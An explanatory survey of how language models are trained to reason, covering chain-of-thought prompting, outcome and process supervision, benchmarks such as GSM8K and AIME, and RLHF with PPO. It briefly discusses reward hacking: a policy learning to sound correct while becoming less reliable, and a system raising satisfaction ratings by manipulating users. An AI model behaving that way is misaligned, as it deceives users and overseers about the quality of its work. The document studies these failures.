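# How language models are trained to reason: chain-of-thought, process supervision and reinforcement learning

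## Written reasoning and the two ways to reward it

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. The intermediate text is called the model's chain of thought, and one instance of it is called a trace. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) are the best-known early examples of reasoning models. Such models beat ordinary language models mainly on mathematics, programming and other tasks that take several steps. Three lines of research led to them. Some researchers looked for prompts that would get a model to write out steps. Others applied reinforcement learning, at first to fit models to human preferences and later to raise the share of answers that a program could confirm as right. A third group studied whether to reward the final result or each step leading to it.

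### How a language model writes and learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. What people call reasoning in such a model is this same loop, many times over, as Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, point out. Written steps can therefore change the answer, because each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next token. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, the probability of the whole response is a product:

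$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Developers adjust a language model's parameters in stages, which *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes in order. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text and produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning, that material is prompts paired with the answers the model should imitate. Prompting a model does not change its parameters. A prompt is the text the model starts from, and it may contain only an instruction (zero-shot) or an instruction with a few worked examples (few-shot).

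Imitation needs somebody to supply the text to imitate. Reinforcement learning needs only a score. In its vocabulary the language model is the policy, a complete response sampled from it is a rollout, and the score is the reward. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) gives the objective for questions $x$ with known answers $a$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)} \left[ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \, r(y,a) \right]$$

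The inner average is over the policy's responses to one question, and the outer average is over questions. The reward $r$ is 1 if the response agrees with the known answer and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to write a worked solution. *ReSyn* (2026) describes one round of training as drawing a question, sampling a group of candidate solutions, running the answer checker on each, and changing $\theta$ so that the correct solutions become more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. If the model answers a question eight times and gets it right three times, the update raises the probability of those three responses and lowers that of the other five.

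In this set-up, each response is one episode, meaning one run of a task from start to finish, like a game of chess. The response may be thousands of tokens long, but it receives only a single numerical reward, at the end. In the simplest version, every token in a rewarded response is reinforced equally, including the tokens of a step that was useless or wrong. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem.

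### Outcome and process supervision

A model can reach the right answer through wrong steps, as it did on this school problem. Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? The answer is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) print a model's solution in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. The first step correctly multiplies three outings by two masks to get 6 masks a day. The second states that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", then multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12. The final number is correct, but the second step confuses masks with outings and puts two days into one.

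Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, call the example "lemon-picked" because they chose it for being bad, so it doesn't show how common such traces are. Such a trace could arise because they sampled solutions from the model, kept the ones that ended in the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on those without checking whether the steps made sense.

Outcome supervision is feedback that depends only on the final result. An answer checker compares 12 with 12 and returns a reward of 1. Process supervision gives feedback on each step. For this, the DeepMind group asked human annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that a solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before the mark counts as correct, and everything from the mark onward as incorrect. Applied to the face-mask trace, the two kinds of supervision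 give these labels:

| Line of the trace | Outcome label | Process label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three outings times two masks is 6 masks a day | correct | correct |
| "Goes out 6 face masks", "2 days in a day", so 12 | correct | incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | correct | incorrect |

The process label in the last row is negative even though 12 is the right answer, because the label shows whether all the steps so far are sound, and one of them is not.

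Labels like these can train a reward model, a second language model that scores solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from the outcome labels, so its score after any step estimates the chance that the solution will end in the correct answer. A process reward model (PRM) learns from the process labels, and its score estimates the chance that every step so far is correct. The term process supervision also covers training a model to imitate human-written steps, and Uesato and colleagues classify supervised fine-tuning on full solutions this way.

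A trace error is a wrong step in a solution that reaches the right final answer. Uesato and colleagues counted these separately because checking against an answer key removes wrong answers but leaves trace errors, which a pupil may then see. Their two kinds of training produced similar rates of wrong answers, but training on outcomes alone produced more trace errors.

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) formalizes this distinction. Under outcome supervision, the learner receives whole trajectories with their results but no labels on the steps, so any evidence that step $t$ was wrong has to come from differences in results between trajectories. Under process supervision, the learner also receives a label, 0 or 1, for every step. In intermediate cases, only every $k$-th step is labeled. With outcome supervision alone, the learner could detect the muddled step in the face-mask trace only indirectly,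 from other solutions in which a similar muddle led to a wrong number.

In mathematics that will happen fairly often, because bad steps usually lead to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues warn against assuming the same in other fields. For example, a system rated on user satisfaction might raise its ratings by manipulating users, so a bad process would improve the measured outcome. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using outcomes where success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback elsewhere.

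Final answers, however, require much less human labelling. In their data, a final answer takes one to four tokens per question, while a written solution takes hundreds. Dense feedback can also lead to reward hacking, where the policy raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that a PRM that favours plausible-looking steps over valid ones can teach the policy to sound correct while it becomes less reliable.

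Both kinds of supervision judge written text. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for a separate property, which is whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer.

### The tests

The face-mask problem comes from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021. Every final answer is a whole number. MATH, from the same year, has harder problems from school competitions, and their answers may be expressions such as $x^2 - 5$. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a real contest for strong high-school students. It has 15 questions, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999, and the median entrant has historically solved between four and six, according to Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), a leaderboard page. Two versions appear each year, for a total of 30 problems, which the UK AI Security Institute's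 *AIME 2026* scores by numeric match.

All three tests grade only the final answer, so the face-mask trace would get full marks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning.

Because sampling is random, a model may solve a problem on one try and miss it on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single response is correct, in other words ordinary accuracy. Vals AI ran each model eight times on the 2024 and 2025 papers and averaged the results, a sensible precaution when one question on a 30-question set is worth more than three points. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If each response to a problem is right with probability $p$, then

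$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

so a problem with a pass@1 of 10% has a pass@10 of about 65%. Evaluators do not know $p$. They sample $n$ responses, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what share of all possible sets of $k$ responses contains at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The reported figure, averaged over problems, measures how often at least one of the policy's $k$ responses is correct. This overstates what a user gets, since the user still has to find the correct response among the $k$. Luck also raises the score when $k$ is large. A program that picks AIME answers at random is right once in a thousand tries on average, but its pass@1000 is about 63%.

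GSM8K and MATH no longer separate leading models. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a saturated legacy benchmark with almost no diagnostic use for frontier models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest result observed. Their index rates saturation as high or very high for 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. They add that saturation can be good news if the models have really mastered the task.

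The strongest models have also come close to the maximum score on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no MATH-500 score, perhaps for that reason.

AIME scores are also now close to the maximum. On the Vals AI leaderboard, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 14%, o1 71% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 98%, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Some of the rise on older AIME exams may come from memorization, since *MathArena* (2025) found significant contamination of AIME 2024 in most leading models, meaning that they had probably seen the problems in training. Older scores on these tests remain useful for comparing two training methods applied to the same model, which is how most experiments on reasoning used them.

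### From 2021 to 2026

Work on chain of thought, reward models and reinforcement learning began separately and came together in 2024. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K along with a verifier, their name for an ORM, that picked the best of many sampled solutions. In 2022 Wei and colleagues showed that worked examples in a prompt could get a large model to produce a chain of thought, Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process supervision. The following year Lightman and colleagues published PRM800K, a large collection of human step labels, and the Math-Shepherd project found a way to label steps without annotators. In 2024 reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath and Tulu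 3, replaced the model of human preferences with an answer checker, and OpenAI reported that o1 improved both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 as an open model. Later work still used step-level rewards. PRIME, also from 2025, derives them from outcome labels, which avoids a separate annotation stage, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains. *VeriGate* (2026) adds step-level supervision to GRPO, the algorithm from DeepSeekMath that compares several responses to the same question, but warns against using PRM scores as the main reward.

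### How surveys divide the field

Surveys organize this literature differently. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) follows a loop of generating step labels, building PRMs from them, using the PRMs to choose answers or train policies, and collecting better data from the improved policies. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) mainly separates extra computation at test time, when the model answers, from training that changes its parameters. It also separates single models from systems of agents with tools. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), who survey agents, use much the same main division. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) covers only test-time methods and sorts them by procedure, such as parallel sampling or tree search. Plaat and colleagues classify methods by how they generate, evaluate and control steps,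 while *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists five families of technique. Anand and colleagues sort more than 300 papers by kind of reasoning task, under nine headings that include mathematics, common sense and code. The split between training and test time is the most common of these. It fits prompting and reinforcement learning well but reward models badly, because the same PRM can rank finished solutions at test time and supply the reward during training.

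## Chain-of-thought prompting: getting a model to write out its steps

Researchers were training models to write out steps before anyone showed that a prompt could get a model to do so. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues credit Ling and colleagues with pioneering the idea in 2017, when they trained a model from scratch to solve math word problems by writing explanations in ordinary language. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the written solutions in GSM8K.

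Also in 2021, *Show Your Work*, by Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, introduced the "scratchpad", text in which a model writes intermediate results before its answer. To add 29 and 57, the model first writes that 9 + 7 leaves 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 makes 8, and then gives the answer, 86. After fine-tuning on sums of up to eight digits, models with a scratchpad could also do some nine- and ten-digit sums, and larger models got more of them right. Models trained on the answers alone failed completely on the longer sums.

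In one experiment that needed no training, a model of 137 billion parameters was given four examples in the prompt. It evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly when it wrote out its steps in a scratchpad and 8.8% when it didn't. In fine-tuning, however, the method needed enough examples to help. With only 374 Python problems, the model predicted a program's output correctly 5% of the time when it traced the program line by line and 10% when it answered directly.

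### Eight worked examples

An ordinary few-shot prompt pairs questions with bare answers. Wei and colleagues, at Google, added a chain of thought between each question and its answer. In one of their examples, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the question is how many he has now. An ordinary prompt would give only the answer, 11, but theirs first includes the steps that two cans of three make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. They wrote eight such examples by hand and placed all eight before every question in four sets of word problems. The model continues the pattern, so it writes out steps for the new question too.

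They tried this on five families of models. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that a selection of them solved:

| Model | Parameters | Answers only | With chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
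| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The largest PaLM model narrowly passed the previous best result, 55%, which Cobbe and colleagues had reached with a fine-tuned GPT-3 and a verifier.

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only once a model has around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than without them. The threshold is rough, since the method tripled the GSM8K score of PaLM with 62 billion parameters. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, it lowered the same model's score from 48.2% to 46.7%.

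The benefit also depended on how difficult the problems were. On problems that take a single operation, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 90.9% to 88.8% and left the largest PaLM's at 94.1%. The wording of the examples mattered less. When two other members of the team wrote their own chains of thought for the same eight questions, LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6%, compared with 14.3% using the originals.

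### What the ablations rule out

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see whether the rest still works. Wei and colleagues ran three and measured LaMDA's GSM8K score in each.

The steps seem to do more than produce the equation to be solved. When the examples showed just an equation before the answer, LaMDA scored 5.4%, slightly below the 6.5% it reached with no steps. One problem asks for Mike's total score at ping-pong if he scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. Asked for an equation, the model wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which mixes minutes with points. It also got the arithmetic wrong, since the equation equals 9, which happens to be the right answer. With a chain of thought, it found 5 points for the second period and 9 in total. On MAWPS, a collection of easier problems, equations alone raised the score from 43.2% to 50.1%, while a chain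 of thought raised it to 57.9%.

A second possibility is that extra tokens give the model more computation, whatever the tokens are. The test for this used examples with one dot for each character in the equation. LaMDA scored 6.4%, so extra tokens alone did not produce the gain. The test does not show whether a model trained to use the dots would benefit, because LaMDA had no such training.

Writing out the steps improves the answer only if the model writes them first. When the order was reversed, LaMDA scored 6.1%. This is evidence against the explanation that worked examples simply help the model recall relevant knowledge, since the reasoning should then help even when it comes after the answer.

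Wei and colleagues also read 50 LaMDA solutions with correct final answers. They report in the main text that two were correct by coincidence, but in the appendix they report only one, which they print. In that problem, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third go swimming and another third go inside to eat, and the model must find how many are still sunbathing. It calculates 12 swimmers and 12 eaters, then answers 12 without subtracting, which is a trace error. A rate of one or two in 50 is low, but LaMDA solved only about 14% of GSM8K, presumably the easier problems, and a free-form number is hard to get right by luck. Wei and colleagues expected many more such cases on multiple-choice questions.

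### One sentence in place of the examples

Worked examples have to suit the task. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) got most of the benefit without any, by placing the sentence "Let's think step by step" where the answer would begin. The model continues with its reasoning. A second prompt contains the question, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model fills in the result.

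Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised an instruction-tuned GPT-3's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. With eight worked examples in the prompt instead, the model reached 48.7%. On MultiArith, a set of simpler problems that take several steps, adding the sentence raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%.

Kojima and colleagues compared 16 openings on MultiArith. "First," did nearly as well as the best opening, at 77.3%, and "Let's think" reached 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." got 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, both close to the score with no opening at all. So the opening has to lead into reasoning. Worked examples of the wrong kind also did much worse than the best opening. The model solved only 27.0% of MultiArith when given chains of thought from a multiple-choice test of common sense.

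### Voting over several traces

These experiments used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token every time and so gives one trace per question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many traces and took a majority vote on the final answers. If $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ are the answers from $m$ traces, the method returns

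$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if trace $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The wording of the traces plays no part in the count.

In one problem from "Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models", Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding ignored the second stop and gave 60 − 20 = 40. Two sampled traces reached the correct answer, 25, one by calculating 60 − 20 − 15 and the other 45 − 20. If five samples ended in 25, 40, 25, 45 and 25, self-consistency would return 25 because it is the most common answer.

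The correct answer wins if it gets more votes than any other answer, even if it gets less than half. If each trace has a 40% chance of reaching 25 and no more than a 20% chance of reaching any particular wrong answer, then among 40 traces, 25 would get about 16 votes and each wrong answer about 8 at most. The vote would nearly always be right. Voting fails when too many traces make the same mistake. If the other 60% all made Henry's first mistake, their answer of 40 would win by about 24 votes to 16, and sampling more traces would make it even more likely to win.

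On GSM8K, taking a majority vote over 40 samples raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the trace, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1% for PaLM). Accuracy was higher when more of the traces agreed on the winning answer, so a split vote is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. Forty samples take about forty times as much compute as one, but Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 brought most of the gain. Voting needs no reward model or answer key, but it works only where answers can be compared for equality.

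### Why written steps add computing power

A transformer, the type of network behind all these models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers in sequence, processing all input positions in parallel within each layer. If each operation in a calculation needs the previous result, the number of layers limits how many stages the model can complete, however hard the problem. Nye and colleagues suggested that this partly explained why models were bad at executing algorithms. Once the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input, starting again from the first layer.

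This may also be why the dots didn't help LaMDA. A dot is the same token whatever the model has computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer. Adding dots lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of them.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) turned the argument into theorems in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. One of their tasks is to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo a prime $p$, which means keeping only the remainder after division by $p$. The written solution carries out one operation per step. Modulo 7, (2 + 3) × 4 − 1 becomes 5 × 4 − 1, then 6 − 1 (because dividing 20 by 7 leaves a remainder of 6), then 5.

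Their negative result concerns transformers that answer at once, with a fixed number of layers and a width that can grow as any polynomial in the input length $n$. For some $n$, no such transformer gets every expression right. The proof compares two classes of problems. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, with gates that can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. $\mathsf{NC}^1$ contains the problems solvable by circuits whose gates take two inputs, but whose depth can grow with the logarithm of $n$. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, and the arithmetic task is at least as hard as any problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$.

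A five-layer network of constant width can handle expressions of any length if it writes out its steps. Each token it writes is fed back in as input, so the effective depth grows with the length of the chain.

How much a model gains depends on how many steps it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for inputs of length $n$:

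| Steps before the answer | What transformers can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | At most $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | At most problems that need memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| About $n$ | Everything a finite-state machine can recognize, and possibly more |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly $\mathsf{P}$, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a finite number. Tracking five cups as someone swaps them is a task such a machine can do. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem where writing out a logarithmic number of steps would help a model.

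These results rest on several assumptions. The gap between answering at once and writing steps depends on $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, a conjecture that *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes as widely believed. Both groups let the network store numbers to about $\log n$ bits of precision. For their positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal also use idealized attention, which spreads its weight equally over the tokens it selects and ignores the rest, and they slightly alter how the network masks and normalizes its inputs. The general picture has stayed the same under other assumptions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with constant precision, and the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) places essentially all known results without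 written steps inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

A theorem about expressive power shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will produce them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on arithmetic, linear equations and two standard problems from computer science, with a million examples per dataset. Three-layer models trained with worked steps reached nearly perfect accuracy. Models trained only on final answers mostly stayed below 60%, even with more layers. In the arithmetic task, a model trained on expressions with up to 15 operators still did well on expressions with 16 to 18 operators.

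None of this proves that extra depth explains the gains on GSM8K. The theorems concern inputs of growing length, while a school problem may take two or three operations, which a network with dozens of layers could well perform in a single pass. The ping-pong example suggests a simpler benefit, which is that the model can work through the question one sentence at a time. Feng and colleagues also don't explain why a particular prompt makes the model write out its steps.

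### Where the prompt stops helping

Written steps can make answers worse. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Wang and colleagues found that the largest PaLM model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 79.1% when the examples included reasoning, although voting then raised it to 86.3%. Kojima and colleagues found no gain on common sense questions. When asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model wrote that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it chose "house" instead of the correct answer, "child's room".

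Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. The large gains from chain-of-thought prompting were in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, direct answers were almost exactly as accurate as answers with written steps unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. This fits the theory, since a question that depends on recall needs little serial computation.

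Newer models no longer need to be huge to reason in steps, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes partly to fine-tuning for chain of thought. They also write out steps without being prompted to, because their training data contains many worked solutions. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) raises the possibility that chain-of-thought prompts now hinder these models. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that the prompts modestly improved average performance in models without built-in reasoning but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models improved only marginally with the prompts and took 20% to 80% longer to answer.

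Such figures depend on what counts as a direct answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in the baseline. They also tested 29 open-weight models with two baselines. In the "requested" baseline, they asked for the final answer alone. In the "forced" baseline, they began the answer themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 tokens. In the requested baseline, the models ran past 16 tokens 43% of the time on both GSM8K and MATH-500. A language model acting as judge found reasoning in more than 60% of a sample of those long answers. When told to show no working under any circumstances, the models still gave long answers about a third of the time.

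The 100-billion-parameter threshold seen in the models of 2022 does not hold for these 29 models. All of them have 35 billion parameters or fewer, yet the third that gained most improved by an average of 69 points on GSM8K over their requested answers.

The most accurate model tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off. On the MATH-500 problems with numeric answers, "Let's think step by step" raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with requested answers and by 16.0 points compared with forced ones. The model had answered 79% of the requests at length. If those answers were about as accurate as reasoned ones, only the other 21% could improve, and a 16.0-point gain on those would raise overall accuracy by about 3.4 points (0.21 × 16.0), close to the measured 2.7.

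So the prompt adds very little to this model, but writing out steps still helps a good deal. The 16.0 figure measures the effect of writing out steps only approximately, because starting a model's reply and cutting it short can affect its answers in other ways. Wei and colleagues' original experiments are less open to the objection, because their baseline showed the model eight examples that gave only the answers. In the 2026 panel, five such examples cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

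## Reinforcement learning from human preferences

Unlike prompting, reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, and for many tasks, such as summarizing a text or giving advice, no program can compute one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the score on people's preferences. People compare responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that the reward model scores its responses higher.

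Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and video games. OpenAI applied it to summarizing text in 2020 and to following general instructions in 2022. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits the method with making ChatGPT's success possible.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Some goals, such as a good backflip, are easy to recognize but hard to write as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two clips of a simulated robot or game, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

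To turn these choices into scores, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It works like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the reward model $r$ predicts this choice with probability

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

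where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If two responses score 2 and 1, the probability that a person prefers the first is $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, since only the difference counts.

Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the comparisons. If the person did choose the response that scored 2, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose the other one, it is 1.31, and the update moves the two scores toward the opposite order.

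Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks with 700 comparisons per task, and the agents did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. A robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but never got past the first level of Q*bert. Each result with human labels on these standard tasks comes from a single run.

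Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons as the agent's behavior changed, because a reward model trained only on comparisons from the start of training captured just part of the task. In Pong, the agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys.

### The KL penalty

A reward model can be trusted only on text similar to the text that people compared. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, dealt with this by charging the policy for moving away from its starting point. They first fine-tuned a model to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. That model became the reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They then trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries, of which they released 64,832, and gave the policy the reward

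$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to write a certain summary. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3, and a summary that the reward model scores at 2 earns 1.7. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The objective of RLHF is therefore

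$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably, and also makes the policy less likely to give the same kind of response every time.

Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the ones the Reddit users had written in 61% of comparisons. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate, the rate was 43%. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the preference rates by about 5 points. The reward model also favored length more than people did. When a labeler had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher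 only 62.6% of the time.

### PPO and the value model

Stiennon and colleagues optimized this reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had developed for robotics and games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). The reward model scores only complete responses, but PPO updates the probability of each token, so it needs an advantage for each token, a measure of how much better things went than expected.

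The expectation comes from a value model, another network that reads a partial response and predicts the reward the finished response will get. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction made just before that token. For a response with a reward of 2.0, a prediction of 1.2 gives an advantage of +0.8, and the token becomes more likely. A prediction of 2.5 gives an advantage of −0.5, and the token becomes less likely. Stiennon and colleagues started the value model as a copy of the reward model and kept its parameters separate from the policy's, so that its updates would not damage the policy early in training.

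PPO uses each batch of responses for several updates. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses, and repeated updates on old responses can change it far too much. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability when the response was sampled. With $\hat{A}_t$ as the advantage, it maximizes

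$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. For example, if $\epsilon = 0.2$, the advantage is +2 and a token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.15, the ratio is 1.5. The unclipped term is then 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The objective takes the minimum, 2.4, which it had already reached at a probability of 0.12, so the policy gains nothing by raising the probability further. If the advantage were −2 instead, the terms would be −3.0 and −2.4. The minimum would be the unclipped −3.0, so the update could still bring the probability back down.

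Schulman and colleagues compared methods on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ scored 0.82, while leaving the updates unlimited scored −0.39. Clipping compares the policy only with its own recent version, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. RLHF therefore also uses a KL penalty, which compares the policy with a fixed reference model.

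### InstructGPT

The three steps became a standard recipe with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained to do what users asked. Most of their prompts came from customers of OpenAI, and nearly half asked the model to generate text, a kind of task that rarely has an answer key. About 40 contractors did the labeling:

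| Step | Prompts | What the labelers supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | Written answers to imitate |
| Reward model | 33,000 | Rankings of four to nine responses |
| PPO | 31,000 | Nothing |

A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so it gives far more data than one comparison. But many of these pairs share a response, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent. Processing all the pairs from a prompt at once stopped the overfitting.

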